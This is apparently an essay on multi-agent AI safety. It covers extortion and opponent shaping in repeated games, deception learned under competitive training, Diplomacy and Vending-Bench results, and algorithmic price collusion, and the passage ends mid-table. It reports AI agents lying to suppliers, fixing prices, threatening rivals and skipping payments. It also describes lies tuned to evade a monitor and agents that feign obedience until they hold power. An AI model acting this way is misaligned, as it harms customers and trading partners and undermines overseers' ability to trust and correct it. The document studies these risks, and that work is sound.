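Each player's gain is the amount they earn above the 1 point from mutual defection. The extortioner's gain is 2*a* − *b* + 4*c*, and the opponent's is 2*a* + 4*b* − *c*. Subtracting three times the opponent's gain from the extortioner's leaves 7*c* − 4*a* − 13*b*, which is zero by the equation above. The extortioner's gain is therefore three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

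If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. She then earns an average of 41/11 (about 3.73) per round, and he earns 21/11 (about 1.91). If he always defects, both earn 1. He can improve his own score only by improving hers three times as much. A learner that only moves towards higher reward therefore tends to end up cooperating fully, on terms that are bad for it.

Press and Dyson add that only a player with a theory of mind can do better. A player who recognises the extortion can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. The repeated game then resembles the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The understanding of others that helps a player plan a threat is therefore also the best defence against this kind of extortion.

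The same mathematics also yields much more cooperative strategies. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) points out that many of the best-known strategies for the repeated game, including tit-for-tat and its more forgiving variant, also enforce a straight-line relation between the two players' payoffs. If the extortioner above changes her factor from 3 to 1, she can play plain tit-for-tat.

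A generous strategy measures from the 3 points of mutual cooperation instead of the 1 point of mutual defection. The player makes sure that whenever the two fall short of 3, her own shortfall is three times the opponent's. One way to do this is to cooperate with probability 1 after both cooperated, 2/11 after only she did, 1 after only the opponent did, and 4/11 after both defected. These are the average payoffs in long games, with the player's own first:

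| Opponent | Extortionate player | Generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73, 1.91 | 3, 3 |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Extortionate | 1, 1 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Generous | 2.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 |

The extortioner never earns less than her opponent, and the generous player never earns more. Yet in a population of only these two types, generous players do better because they earn more than extortioners against either type (1.5 instead of 1 against an extortioner, and 3 instead of 2.5 against a generous player). Two generous players keep cooperating, while two extortioners get stuck in mutual defection. Extortion does best against players who always cooperate, which is one reason to worry about agents trained to be helpful to everyone.

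Experiments with people have had mixed results. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous player. The extortioners outscored all their human opponents but earned less than the generous players did, because people refused to cooperate fully with them even when this reduced their own earnings. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortioners earned more than generous players when the games were long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs then averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people see little point in punishing a program, though the longer games may also have given them time to learn that resisting reduced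 their earnings. People's readiness to punish unfairness may protect them less when the other party is a machine.

### Opponent shaping

Press and Dyson's extortioner follows a fixed rule and relies on the opponent to adapt. In opponent shaping, an agent learns to steer that adaptation. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the method that much of the later work builds on.

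Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that determine how the two agents play, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected long-run rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as though the other agent were going to stay the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the update that the other agent is about to make in its own interest, and η is the size of its learning step. For small steps, the objective is roughly V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂. The added term is how much the LOLA agent would gain or lose from the other agent's next update, and the LOLA agent changes its own behavior so that this update benefits it.

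In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can't encourage cooperation by influencing what the other agent learns, because cooperating more only teaches the other to defect faster. In the repeated game, an agent can also adjust how it responds to the result of each round, which lets it make cooperation more rewarding than defection for the other agent.

Foerster's team tested this in a game where each player got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player −3. Pairs of LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat in 81 per cent of 50 runs, with an average payoff of −1.06, compared with 21 per cent and −1.98 for ordinary learners. In a second game, agents collected coloured coins, and an agent lost 2 points whenever the other took a coin of its colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own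 colour, while ordinary learners took whatever coins they could reach. The LOLA agents' share fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate each other's settings from behaviour instead of reading them directly.

The results of mixed pairs matter more for the coercion argument. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it earned −1.28 and the learner earned −1.54. The division was unequal, but both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, who earned −1.99 each. The LOLA agent did best against another LOLA agent, where both earned −1.04, so in this game it had no reason to prefer a naive opponent. The team nevertheless describes LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner and expects that someone could find ways to exploit LOLA in turn. *COLA* (2022) identifies one weakness, which is that a LOLA agent assumes its opponent is naive and doesn't account for the opponent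 trying to shape it.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) connected this directly to extortion by training agents to shape naive learners and comparing the resulting strategies with Press and Dyson's formula. In 64 runs, the formula fitted the learned strategies well but did not fit random ones. Nobody had programmed the agents to extort. When agents of the same kind also had to play against each other, they shifted to cooperation.

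Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google studied this process step by step in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents were small sequence models, which predict what comes next in a series, as language models do, but without using language. They first trained an agent against many random fixed strategies, and it learned to work out within a single 100-round game whom it was facing and how best to respond. They then froze that agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort the first by exploiting its readiness to adapt within a game. Finally, they let two such extortioners play each other and keep learning, and each pushed the other into becoming more cooperative.

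This last result differs from the table above, in which two extortioners keep earning 1 each. Press and Dyson's players never change their strategies, whereas these agents kept adjusting to one another. Variety among the opponents also mattered. Agents that trained only against another learner fell into mutual defection, as did agents that were told whom they were facing and so didn't have to work it out.

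Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested shaping with language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small open model from Google. One copy updated itself after every 20 rounds to increase its own reward. The other, the shaper, saw running totals of past results and updated itself only after five such blocks, so its training rewarded it for whatever its play had done to the opponent in the meantime. Average rewards per round, after training, were as follows:

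| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so neither can gain from cooperating. The Stag Hunt shows the clearest benefit from shaping. Without a shaper, 90 per cent of runs ended with both players hunting hare, and with one, they consistently ended with both hunting stag. The method was the same in every game, and whether it produced exploitation or cooperation depended on the payoffs.

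The striking exploitation figures are due in good part to how poorly the opponents learned. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent could have scored at least 1 by always defecting, but it scored 0.10. In Matching Pennies, it could have averaged zero by choosing at random. Press and Dyson's victim gives in because doing so raises its score, whereas this opponent learned a habit that left it with almost nothing. A more capable learner might not be exploited this way, but a more capable shaper might also find subtler methods, particularly if it could talk, since each agent here could only answer with a single symbol for its move.

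In a further test, the researchers changed the shaper's own payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. All runs then reached mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the opponent earned 2.86 instead of 0.10. But when they rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to one where the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected.

### Does research on cooperation make agents more coercive?

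The shared mathematics shows only that cooperative skill could serve coercion. Tit-for-tat and extortion may differ by one number in a formula, but an agent that has learned tit-for-tat hasn't learned to extort anyone. The training experiments are stronger evidence, because in the work of Weis and colleagues, extortion was a step on the way to cooperation. Someone who used this method and stopped early, or who trained an agent only against opponents that adapt to it without trying to shape its behavior in return, could end up with an extortioner. Developers can avoid this hazard if they test how their agents treat weaker opponents before using them.

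Other methods carry less of this risk. The language models that Piche's team trained with Advantage Alignment didn't exploit cooperative partners. But they learned to punish greedy ones, and punishment can enforce unfair terms as well as fair ones. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that cooperative and coercive skills will be hard to separate in training, because competition between groups may be one of the best ways to teach agents to cooperate within them.

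How an agent uses these skills depends on its goals, as the change in the shaper's payoffs showed. The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes that strong influence over others would make a misaligned system much more dangerous, and that researchers should be very careful about advancing such skills until they are confident about alignment. This is a better argument for caution than the mathematics because it holds even if cooperative training doesn't make an agent hostile, as long as the skills remain available to an agent whose aims are bad for some other reason.

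Research on extortion also helps potential victims. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to recognise extortionate behaviour from a player's moves, without knowing their strategy in advance. Anyone monitoring agents in a market or a negotiation would need a similar method, which is hard to build without first working out what extortion looks like.

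The worry about practice is mostly that skills learned in one setting will carry over to another, which none of these experiments measures. Opponent shaping may carry over poorly because it needs an opponent that keeps learning from the encounter, although Weis and colleagues found that adapting within a single game was enough. Persuasive communication and theory of mind seem more likely to carry over, since a language model can use them in any conversation. A direct test would train one copy of a language model on cooperative games and another on an equal amount of unrelated work, then compare how well they extract concessions by threats in a setting new to both. If the copy trained on games did clearly better, that would supply the practical evidence now missing for Dafoe and colleagues' worry.

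## How competitive training changes agents' conduct

An agent can be good at deceiving others and still rarely do it. Skill is how well its deceptions work, and readiness is how often it deceives unprompted when deception would benefit it. Carry-over is whether what the agent learned in a game changes its behaviour elsewhere. Extortion and opponent shaping are skills. A further worry is that competition makes agents readier to use such skills, and that they keep using them outside the game.

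### How winning reinforces deception

An agent might be trained to buy stock from simulated suppliers, with a reward for every dollar it saves. If honest haggling gets a dollar off half the time, and inventing a cheaper offer from a rival supplier gets a dollar off 70 per cent of the time, the lie saves an average of 20 cents more per deal. Training then makes the lie more common, for the same reason that it made the agents in Gathering fire their beams. The reward depends only on how much the agent saves, whether or not it lies.

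Training can only reinforce lying if the agent already lies now and then. A small network that starts with no language may never try it, but a language model has learned from a great many stories in which people bluff, so it is likely to try bluffing eventually.

Suppose a monitor now fines the agent $2 for every lie it catches. If it catches a share *c* of them, lying earns, in dollars per deal,

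0.70 − 2*c*

Honesty earns 50 cents, and lying earns more as long as the monitor catches fewer than one lie in ten. The fine also makes it worthwhile to find lies that the monitor misses, since a kind of lie that it catches only one time in twenty earns 10 cents more than honesty. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson raises this problem with trying to fix competitive training by adding a second language model as a grader. He argues that as long as bad conduct earns high rewards, models face pressure to do it more subtly, or even to collude in hiding it.

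This training reinforces lying only because lying earns more. If suppliers remembered who had lied to them and refused to sell to liars, honesty would earn more, and the same training would reinforce honesty.

### Ngo's claims about danger

*Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* argues that multi-agent training is one of the most dangerous ways to build AGI. Ngo finds it plausible that competition with each other led people to develop many of their tendencies to deceive, manipulate and seek power. He expects systems trained on limited tasks, such as answering questions, to be safer and less inclined to pursue their own goals.

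Ngo's third claim is that standard safety techniques won't work in such training, because most of them depend on constructing a safe reward. He relies on Ecoffet and colleagues (2020), who argue that in open-ended environments the reward shapes agents' incentives in ways that are hard to predict. Evolution, for example, selected people only for reproductive success, and they developed language because it helped, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 directly to produce language. A researcher who rewards agents for gathering virtual food can't tell from the reward whether they will learn to trade or to rob each other. He adds that it isn't clear what would count as good behaviour in a simulated world whose tasks don't correspond to anything people want done.

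*Multi-agent safety* explains why a developer might fail to correct an agent's bad motives after training. Its example is an agent that has learned to amass resources because this helped in almost every situation it met. The developer then fine-tunes it to run a company, where hoarding resources for itself is unwelcome. The agent could drop the goal, or it could keep the goal and work out that the best way to achieve it is to feign obedience until it has more power. In both cases it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely, since it takes one extra inference, while the first requires removing a goal that a long period of training reinforced.

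Ngo suggests starting earlier, by putting human instructions into the simulated world and rewarding agents for obeying them, especially when the instructions go against what the agents already want. One commenter objected that this could select for agents that obey only to avoid being killed and would stop once they left the simulation. Another thought the agents might learn to follow instructions only as a means to survival and resources. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped that starting the new training 20 per cent of the way through, rather than 99 per cent, would make a difference.

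In the best reply to the claim about danger, a commenter on the first post pointed out that honesty also arose in people through life in groups. Another commenter answered that this happened because groups could punish lying, and that an AI system dealing with humans would face no such pressure. The first commenter then suggested that multi-agent training might supply that pressure. They didn't settle whether agents that learned honesty this way would be honest with humans or only with each other.

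In the haggling example, too, the agents' conduct depends on the consequences of lying. This narrows Ngo's claim but doesn't refute it. The danger is greatest where agents win by beating strangers who can't punish a lie later, and smaller where agents meet repeatedly and keep track of one another.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding. Meta's AI agent Cicero played 40 online games against people in 2022 and scored more than twice their average. Its developers described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to, but it could still break a promise if its planning program later found a better move.

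*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) disputed that description. In one of its examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to protect England against an invasion there, and once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero had agreed to the invasion before it made the promise. Park and colleagues count systematically creating false beliefs for some purpose other than truth as deception, whether or not the system intends it, so part of the dispute was about what "deception" means.

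In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, and found that Cicero won through tactics but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its language model had learned to write messages by imitating human games, so nobody had rewarded it for lies that worked. The case gives some evidence that Cicero was ready to deceive within the game but had limited skill at it. It doesn't show whether that readiness would carry over to other settings, since Cicero could only play Diplomacy.

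### Lying as part of the rules

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the party game *Among Us*, in which a few players are secretly impostors who kill the others and have to talk their way out of suspicion at meetings. The researchers tested 18 language models and rated them separately for deceiving and for detecting deception. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

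That finding is about skill, because an impostor has to lie to play well. The game therefore can't show whether a model would lie without being assigned that role. The models also hadn't been trained on this game, and those trained with reinforcement learning differed from the rest in other ways too. The Avalon experiments did train models on a hidden-role game, but they also measured mainly skill.

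The study also produced something useful for defence. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity while it pretended to be dishonest, then applied them to the game. Given one deceptive statement and one honest one, the detectors ranked the deceptive one more suspicious over 95 per cent of the time. However, two internal features that were good for detecting lies could not be used to make the model lie less.

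### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested readiness more directly. They had small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and a simulated audience of other language models chose between competing versions. They then trained the writers on what had won and checked the new texts for misrepresentation. Nobody asked for false claims, and the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The main results were these:

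| Setting | Gain in success | Change in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The last figure is a relative increase, so disinformation nearly tripled but could still have been rare. The simulated audience couldn't punish a false claim later, and the haggling agent learned to lie under the same condition. The audience chose between whole texts, so the results also don't show that the false claims caused the wins. El and Zou tested the models on the kind of task they had been trained on, so the results don't show whether the change in conduct carries over to other settings.

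### Vending-Bench Arena

The most detailed evidence about large commercial models comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by email, negotiates, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is its final bank balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

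Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these businesses in the same location, where the agents can email each other, trade and send money. Under the instructions, which Anthropic printed in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on tests that a company publishes with a new model), each agent had to outperform its competitors. Only the most profitable would continue operating after a year, and the others faced shutdown. The Arena tests agents but doesn't train them. It measures how ready they are to misbehave under heavy pressure to win, and they may be much less ready to do so in ordinary use.

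Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 colluded on prices, deceived other players, exploited one who was desperate, and lied to customers about refunds. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, says the model told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had also bought from competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40 per cent. In its review of the year, the model listed unpaid refunds among its successes.

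Anthropic reported that Andon found an early version of Mythos Preview substantially more aggressive than the two models it competed against, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The early version turned a rival into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the rival's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier hadn't billed. Anthropic regretted that it had not been able to give Andon the final version, which it expected to behave at least modestly better because it had scored higher on prosocial behaviour in other tests.

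### The training that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. Andon then ran the new model in Vending-Bench 2 and found no clear cases of the conduct that had caused concern.

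Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms that the lying and power-seeking were gone, but reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it considered whether a proposed agreement was collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. Anderson is therefore right that the lying disappeared once Anthropic removed the training, but wrong that the model also stopped forming cartels.

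Opus 4.8 was also a worse trader than Opus 4.7. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, it ended the year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. By Andon Labs' count, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and the prices it accepted from suppliers were about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

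Some of that loss had causes other than honesty. At the next-lower effort setting, Opus 4.8 made $5,787 and Opus 4.7 made $7,971, so the gap shrank from 73 to 27 per cent. Andon suspects that at full effort, Opus 4.8 wrote so much reasoning that it kept filling its context window and had to condense its memory, losing information each time. It also left its vending machine mostly empty and kept prices higher than customers would pay.

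The before-and-after comparison comes closest to showing how competitive training affects a leading commercial model, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Opus 4.8 was more honest in other work too, such as reporting flaws in code, so other changes may have contributed. Anthropic gives no figures for how much the removed training mattered, and it names that training only for Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.6 had already behaved in similar ways. Still, the company could check its own training records and had little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation.

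If the explanation is right, it also shows that the effects of Anthropic's training carried over from its own environments to a simulation built by someone else, where the dishonesty appeared. The carry-over was limited, however, because both settings concerned business.

### The conduct returns

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 twelve days after Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model again lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival dependent on it. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

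In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is weak evidence at best that the models differ, since two models with the same tendency to form cartels would show a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent around six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails about coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8, so the number of emails can't explain the whole difference.

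Claude Opus 5 followed in July. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model invented competitors' quotes and broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one. Claude noted at one point that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

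The table compares the Claude models' conduct in either version of the simulation with what they earned when running a business alone, at the better of the settings reported:

| Model | Balance alone | Lied or sought control over rivals | Fixed prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | None found | Yes, less often |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
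| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Yes |

The three models with the highest known balances all lied, and a developer who selected models on profit alone would have picked one of them. But misconduct clearly isn't necessary for winning, since Fable 5 finished its Arena runs behind GPT-5.5, which had refused every offer to collude. Selection reinforces deception only where deception raises profit, and the Arena results don't show how much of any model's profit came from deception.

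### Does the conduct leave the game?

The same models look much better in Anthropic's broader tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 rates their underlying model as about as aligned as Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 behaved worse in Andon's simulations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. That card's contents list has no section on Vending-Bench.

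The misconduct may be confined to the simulation. The models often recognised that they were in one, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. It is also possible that the broader tests miss the misconduct because they mostly don't put models into long competitions with other agents, where it tends to appear. Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card that its own testing of that kind was still limited.

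Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused unethical actions, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about integrity. This resembles the worry about agents that obey only while they expect punishment. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what actually drives it, but if a model behaves well only because it might get caught, its good conduct is poor evidence of how it will act when unobserved.

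Training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in other areas, though the evidence here comes from outside competitive games. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

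That control suggests that it matters whether the rules permit lying. A model trained to lie in a game that calls for it may learn only how to play the game. The greater risk would then come from training like El and Zou's, where models are told to be honest but rewarded for texts that violate that instruction. Anderson expects developers to train agents together more often, and in more complex ways, as they prepare them for larger tasks. He thinks that if some of that training simply rewards making money, it might produce conflict and exploitative strategies. He adds that agents trained to resist exploitation might also become harder for their developers to correct, because resisting exploitation and resisting correction both involve holding on to a goal under outside pressure.

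## Price collusion between learning agents

The Claude models in Andon Labs' simulations fixed prices by email, much as a human cartel might. Learning agents can also reach high prices without exchanging messages, which is harder to detect or forbid. Economists have studied this problem for years, so it is the best example of what simulated games can show about harmful cooperation.

Dafoe and colleagues treat collusion as a danger of cooperative skill, separate from coercion. Cooperation benefits the agents who take part, but sometimes at the expense of others, as when criminals build reputation systems to trade with each other. Societies therefore forbid some cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam or competing firms agreeing on prices. Dafoe and colleagues still propose that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good overall, partly because the main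 effect of cooperation is to benefit the cooperators, and harm to outsiders is secondary.

Collusion can hurt customers more than it benefits the firms. Suppose two firms with no costs both sell two products, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total quantity on sale. If they compete, each firm sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32 in total. If each takes one product for itself, it sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36. Together the firms gain 8, but their customers lose 28, measured by the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and the price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents divided up the market in a simulation of this type, where firms choose quantities of several goods and total supply determines the price.

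### How a price stays high without an agreement

Suppose two shops each earn 10 a week while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 that week. If both charge the competitive price, each earns 4. In a single week, the best choice is to undercut, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the shops meet every week, so they can again sustain cooperation by threatening to answer a price cut with the competitive price from then on, a strategy called a grim trigger.

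Whether the threat works depends on how much a shop cares about later profits. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit next week, so with δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 next week is worth 9 now. Keeping the price high forever is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth 18 now and 4 in every later week:

18 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping the price high is at least as good when 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, which means that δ must be at least 8/14, or about 0.57. The general condition is

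δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

A business that changes its prices weekly has a discount factor very close to 1, so it easily meets this condition.

The calculation assumes that the other shop notices the cut within a week. If it takes two weeks, the undercutter earns 18 in each of those weeks, and δ² has to reach 0.57, so δ must be at least 0.76. More sellers also make high prices harder to sustain. If *n* sellers of the same product share the market equally, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five. This assumes that a seller that undercuts slightly takes nearly all of the profit and that competition leaves every seller with none.

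The condition shows when high prices can last, but patient sellers could equally well settle on low ones. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory doesn't predict which outcome a particular learning process will reach. Simulations can help answer that.

### Q-learning in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let sellers learn by a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each situation it may face and a column for each price it may charge. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. After each round, the program moves the entry it has just used part of the way towards

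profit just earned + δ × (highest entry in the row for the new situation)

For example, suppose the old entry is 100, the profit is 10, δ is 0.9, and the highest entry in the new row is 110. The target is then 109, and a program that moves the entry one tenth of the way there sets it to 100.9. The learner usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes explores by trying another. If the rows record the rival's last price, the learner can come to punish a price cut by charging a low price itself.

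Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which firms sell similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. A cheaper product attracts more buyers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing. With two firms and the standard settings, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, is about 1.92. Each firm earns 0.223 per potential buyer at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn about 0.41 for one round, so a discount factor of about 0.39 is enough to sustain that price.

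Calvano and colleagues measure success by an index called profit gain:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The measure is 0 when the firms earn no more than under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. A firm that earned 0.30 per potential buyer in this market would score about 0.68.

The learners consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate. They sustained these prices with limited punishment that nobody had programmed. A price cut led to a period of low prices and then a gradual return to high ones, which is more forgiving than a grim trigger. The result held when Calvano and colleagues gave the firms different costs or demand, changed the number of firms, or added uncertainty.

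### Genuine collusion or poor learning

High prices don't prove collusion, since learning agents may charge them only because they haven't discovered what a price cut would earn. Imagine two copies of a program that try the same prices in the same order, in a market where one buyer chooses the cheaper seller and a tie splits the sale. When both charge 10, each earns 5 on average, and when both charge 9, each earns 4.5. Both programs therefore learn to prefer 10. Neither ever tries charging 9 while the other charges 10, which would earn it 9. This happens because their learning is synchronised, and the effect could disappear if one program experimented at a different time.

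This may have happened in one experiment by Bichler and colleagues, who tested seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. When an algorithm called UCB, which favours prices that might still turn out well, played against itself, the final price was 93 per cent of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. Since UCB learns only from its own profits, not from its rival's prices, synchronised exploration seems a likelier explanation than punishment. By contrast, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had reached competitive prices after ten million rounds.

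Pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own results typically needed about 600,000 rounds to settle on stable prices, so a researcher who stopped early could mistake slow learning for collusion. A better test is to make one algorithm cut its price and see whether the other cuts its own in response before both prices recover. The retaliatory price cuts in the 2020 experiment are therefore better evidence of collusion than the high prices.

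Asker, Fershtman and Pakes objected that the result depends on how the algorithm learns. They found, for example, that telling learners that people buy less at higher prices could substantially change the outcome. Part of the dispute is about asynchronous learners, which update only their estimate for the price they charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the critics' version explored mechanically, whereas earlier studies had used random exploration. They maintain that asynchronous learners acquire genuinely collusive strategies when exploration is random.

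That reply is convincing for the algorithms it covers, but it doesn't show that collusion is a general result of machine learning. Bichler and colleagues report that, in later work, high prices between Q-learners depended on the market and on how the learners explore, how they are tuned and how similar they are. In the team's own markets, PPO, another well-known method, mostly moved towards competitive prices.

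Training time was a more practical objection. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 1,600 years to complete 600,000 rounds. It could train its software in a simulation first, but would then have to guess how its competitors behave. Critics also pointed out that rivals could easily exploit such algorithms.

### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need this training because it has already learned about markets from text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the market from the Q-learning experiment. Each run lasted only 300 rounds. In every round, each copy of the model received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions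 were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, but the profit-focused instructions led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. With the reminder about undercutting, each firm earned an average of 28.6 per round. Competition would give 22.3 and monopoly 33.7, so the profit gain was about 0.55.

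The result doesn't seem to depend on the limitations of GPT-4, which is now an old model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The model's average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers searched GPT-4's notes for mentions of price wars. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned one, but 221 of those were about avoiding it. The team then reset games to an earlier round, replaced the notes with a warning against price wars, and asked the model for a new price. Across 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Notes recommending undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the replacement also erased the model's other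 notes, but their opposite directions show that the content of the notes mattered.

The evidence of actual punishment is weaker. When a rival charged 0.10 less for one round, agents with the profit-focused instructions charged about 0.01 less in the next round, and the effect roughly halved in each round after that. At those averages, a firm that cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 for one round would gain more than twice as much as it lost to its rival's response. The models may respond more strongly to a sudden large cut, but if they don't, the expectation of a price war seems to do more than retaliation to keep prices up.

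GPT-4 also didn't behave as the discount-factor condition predicts. When the researchers told it to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and it mentioned price wars in its notes more often than before. Perhaps any mention of the future, even an instruction to value it less, made the model write about the future more.

### When the sellers differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, got a different result for patience. They used models based on DeepSeek-R1 and gave each one a longer or shorter period over which to maximise profit. They also varied the number of sellers and how much the sellers knew:

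| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
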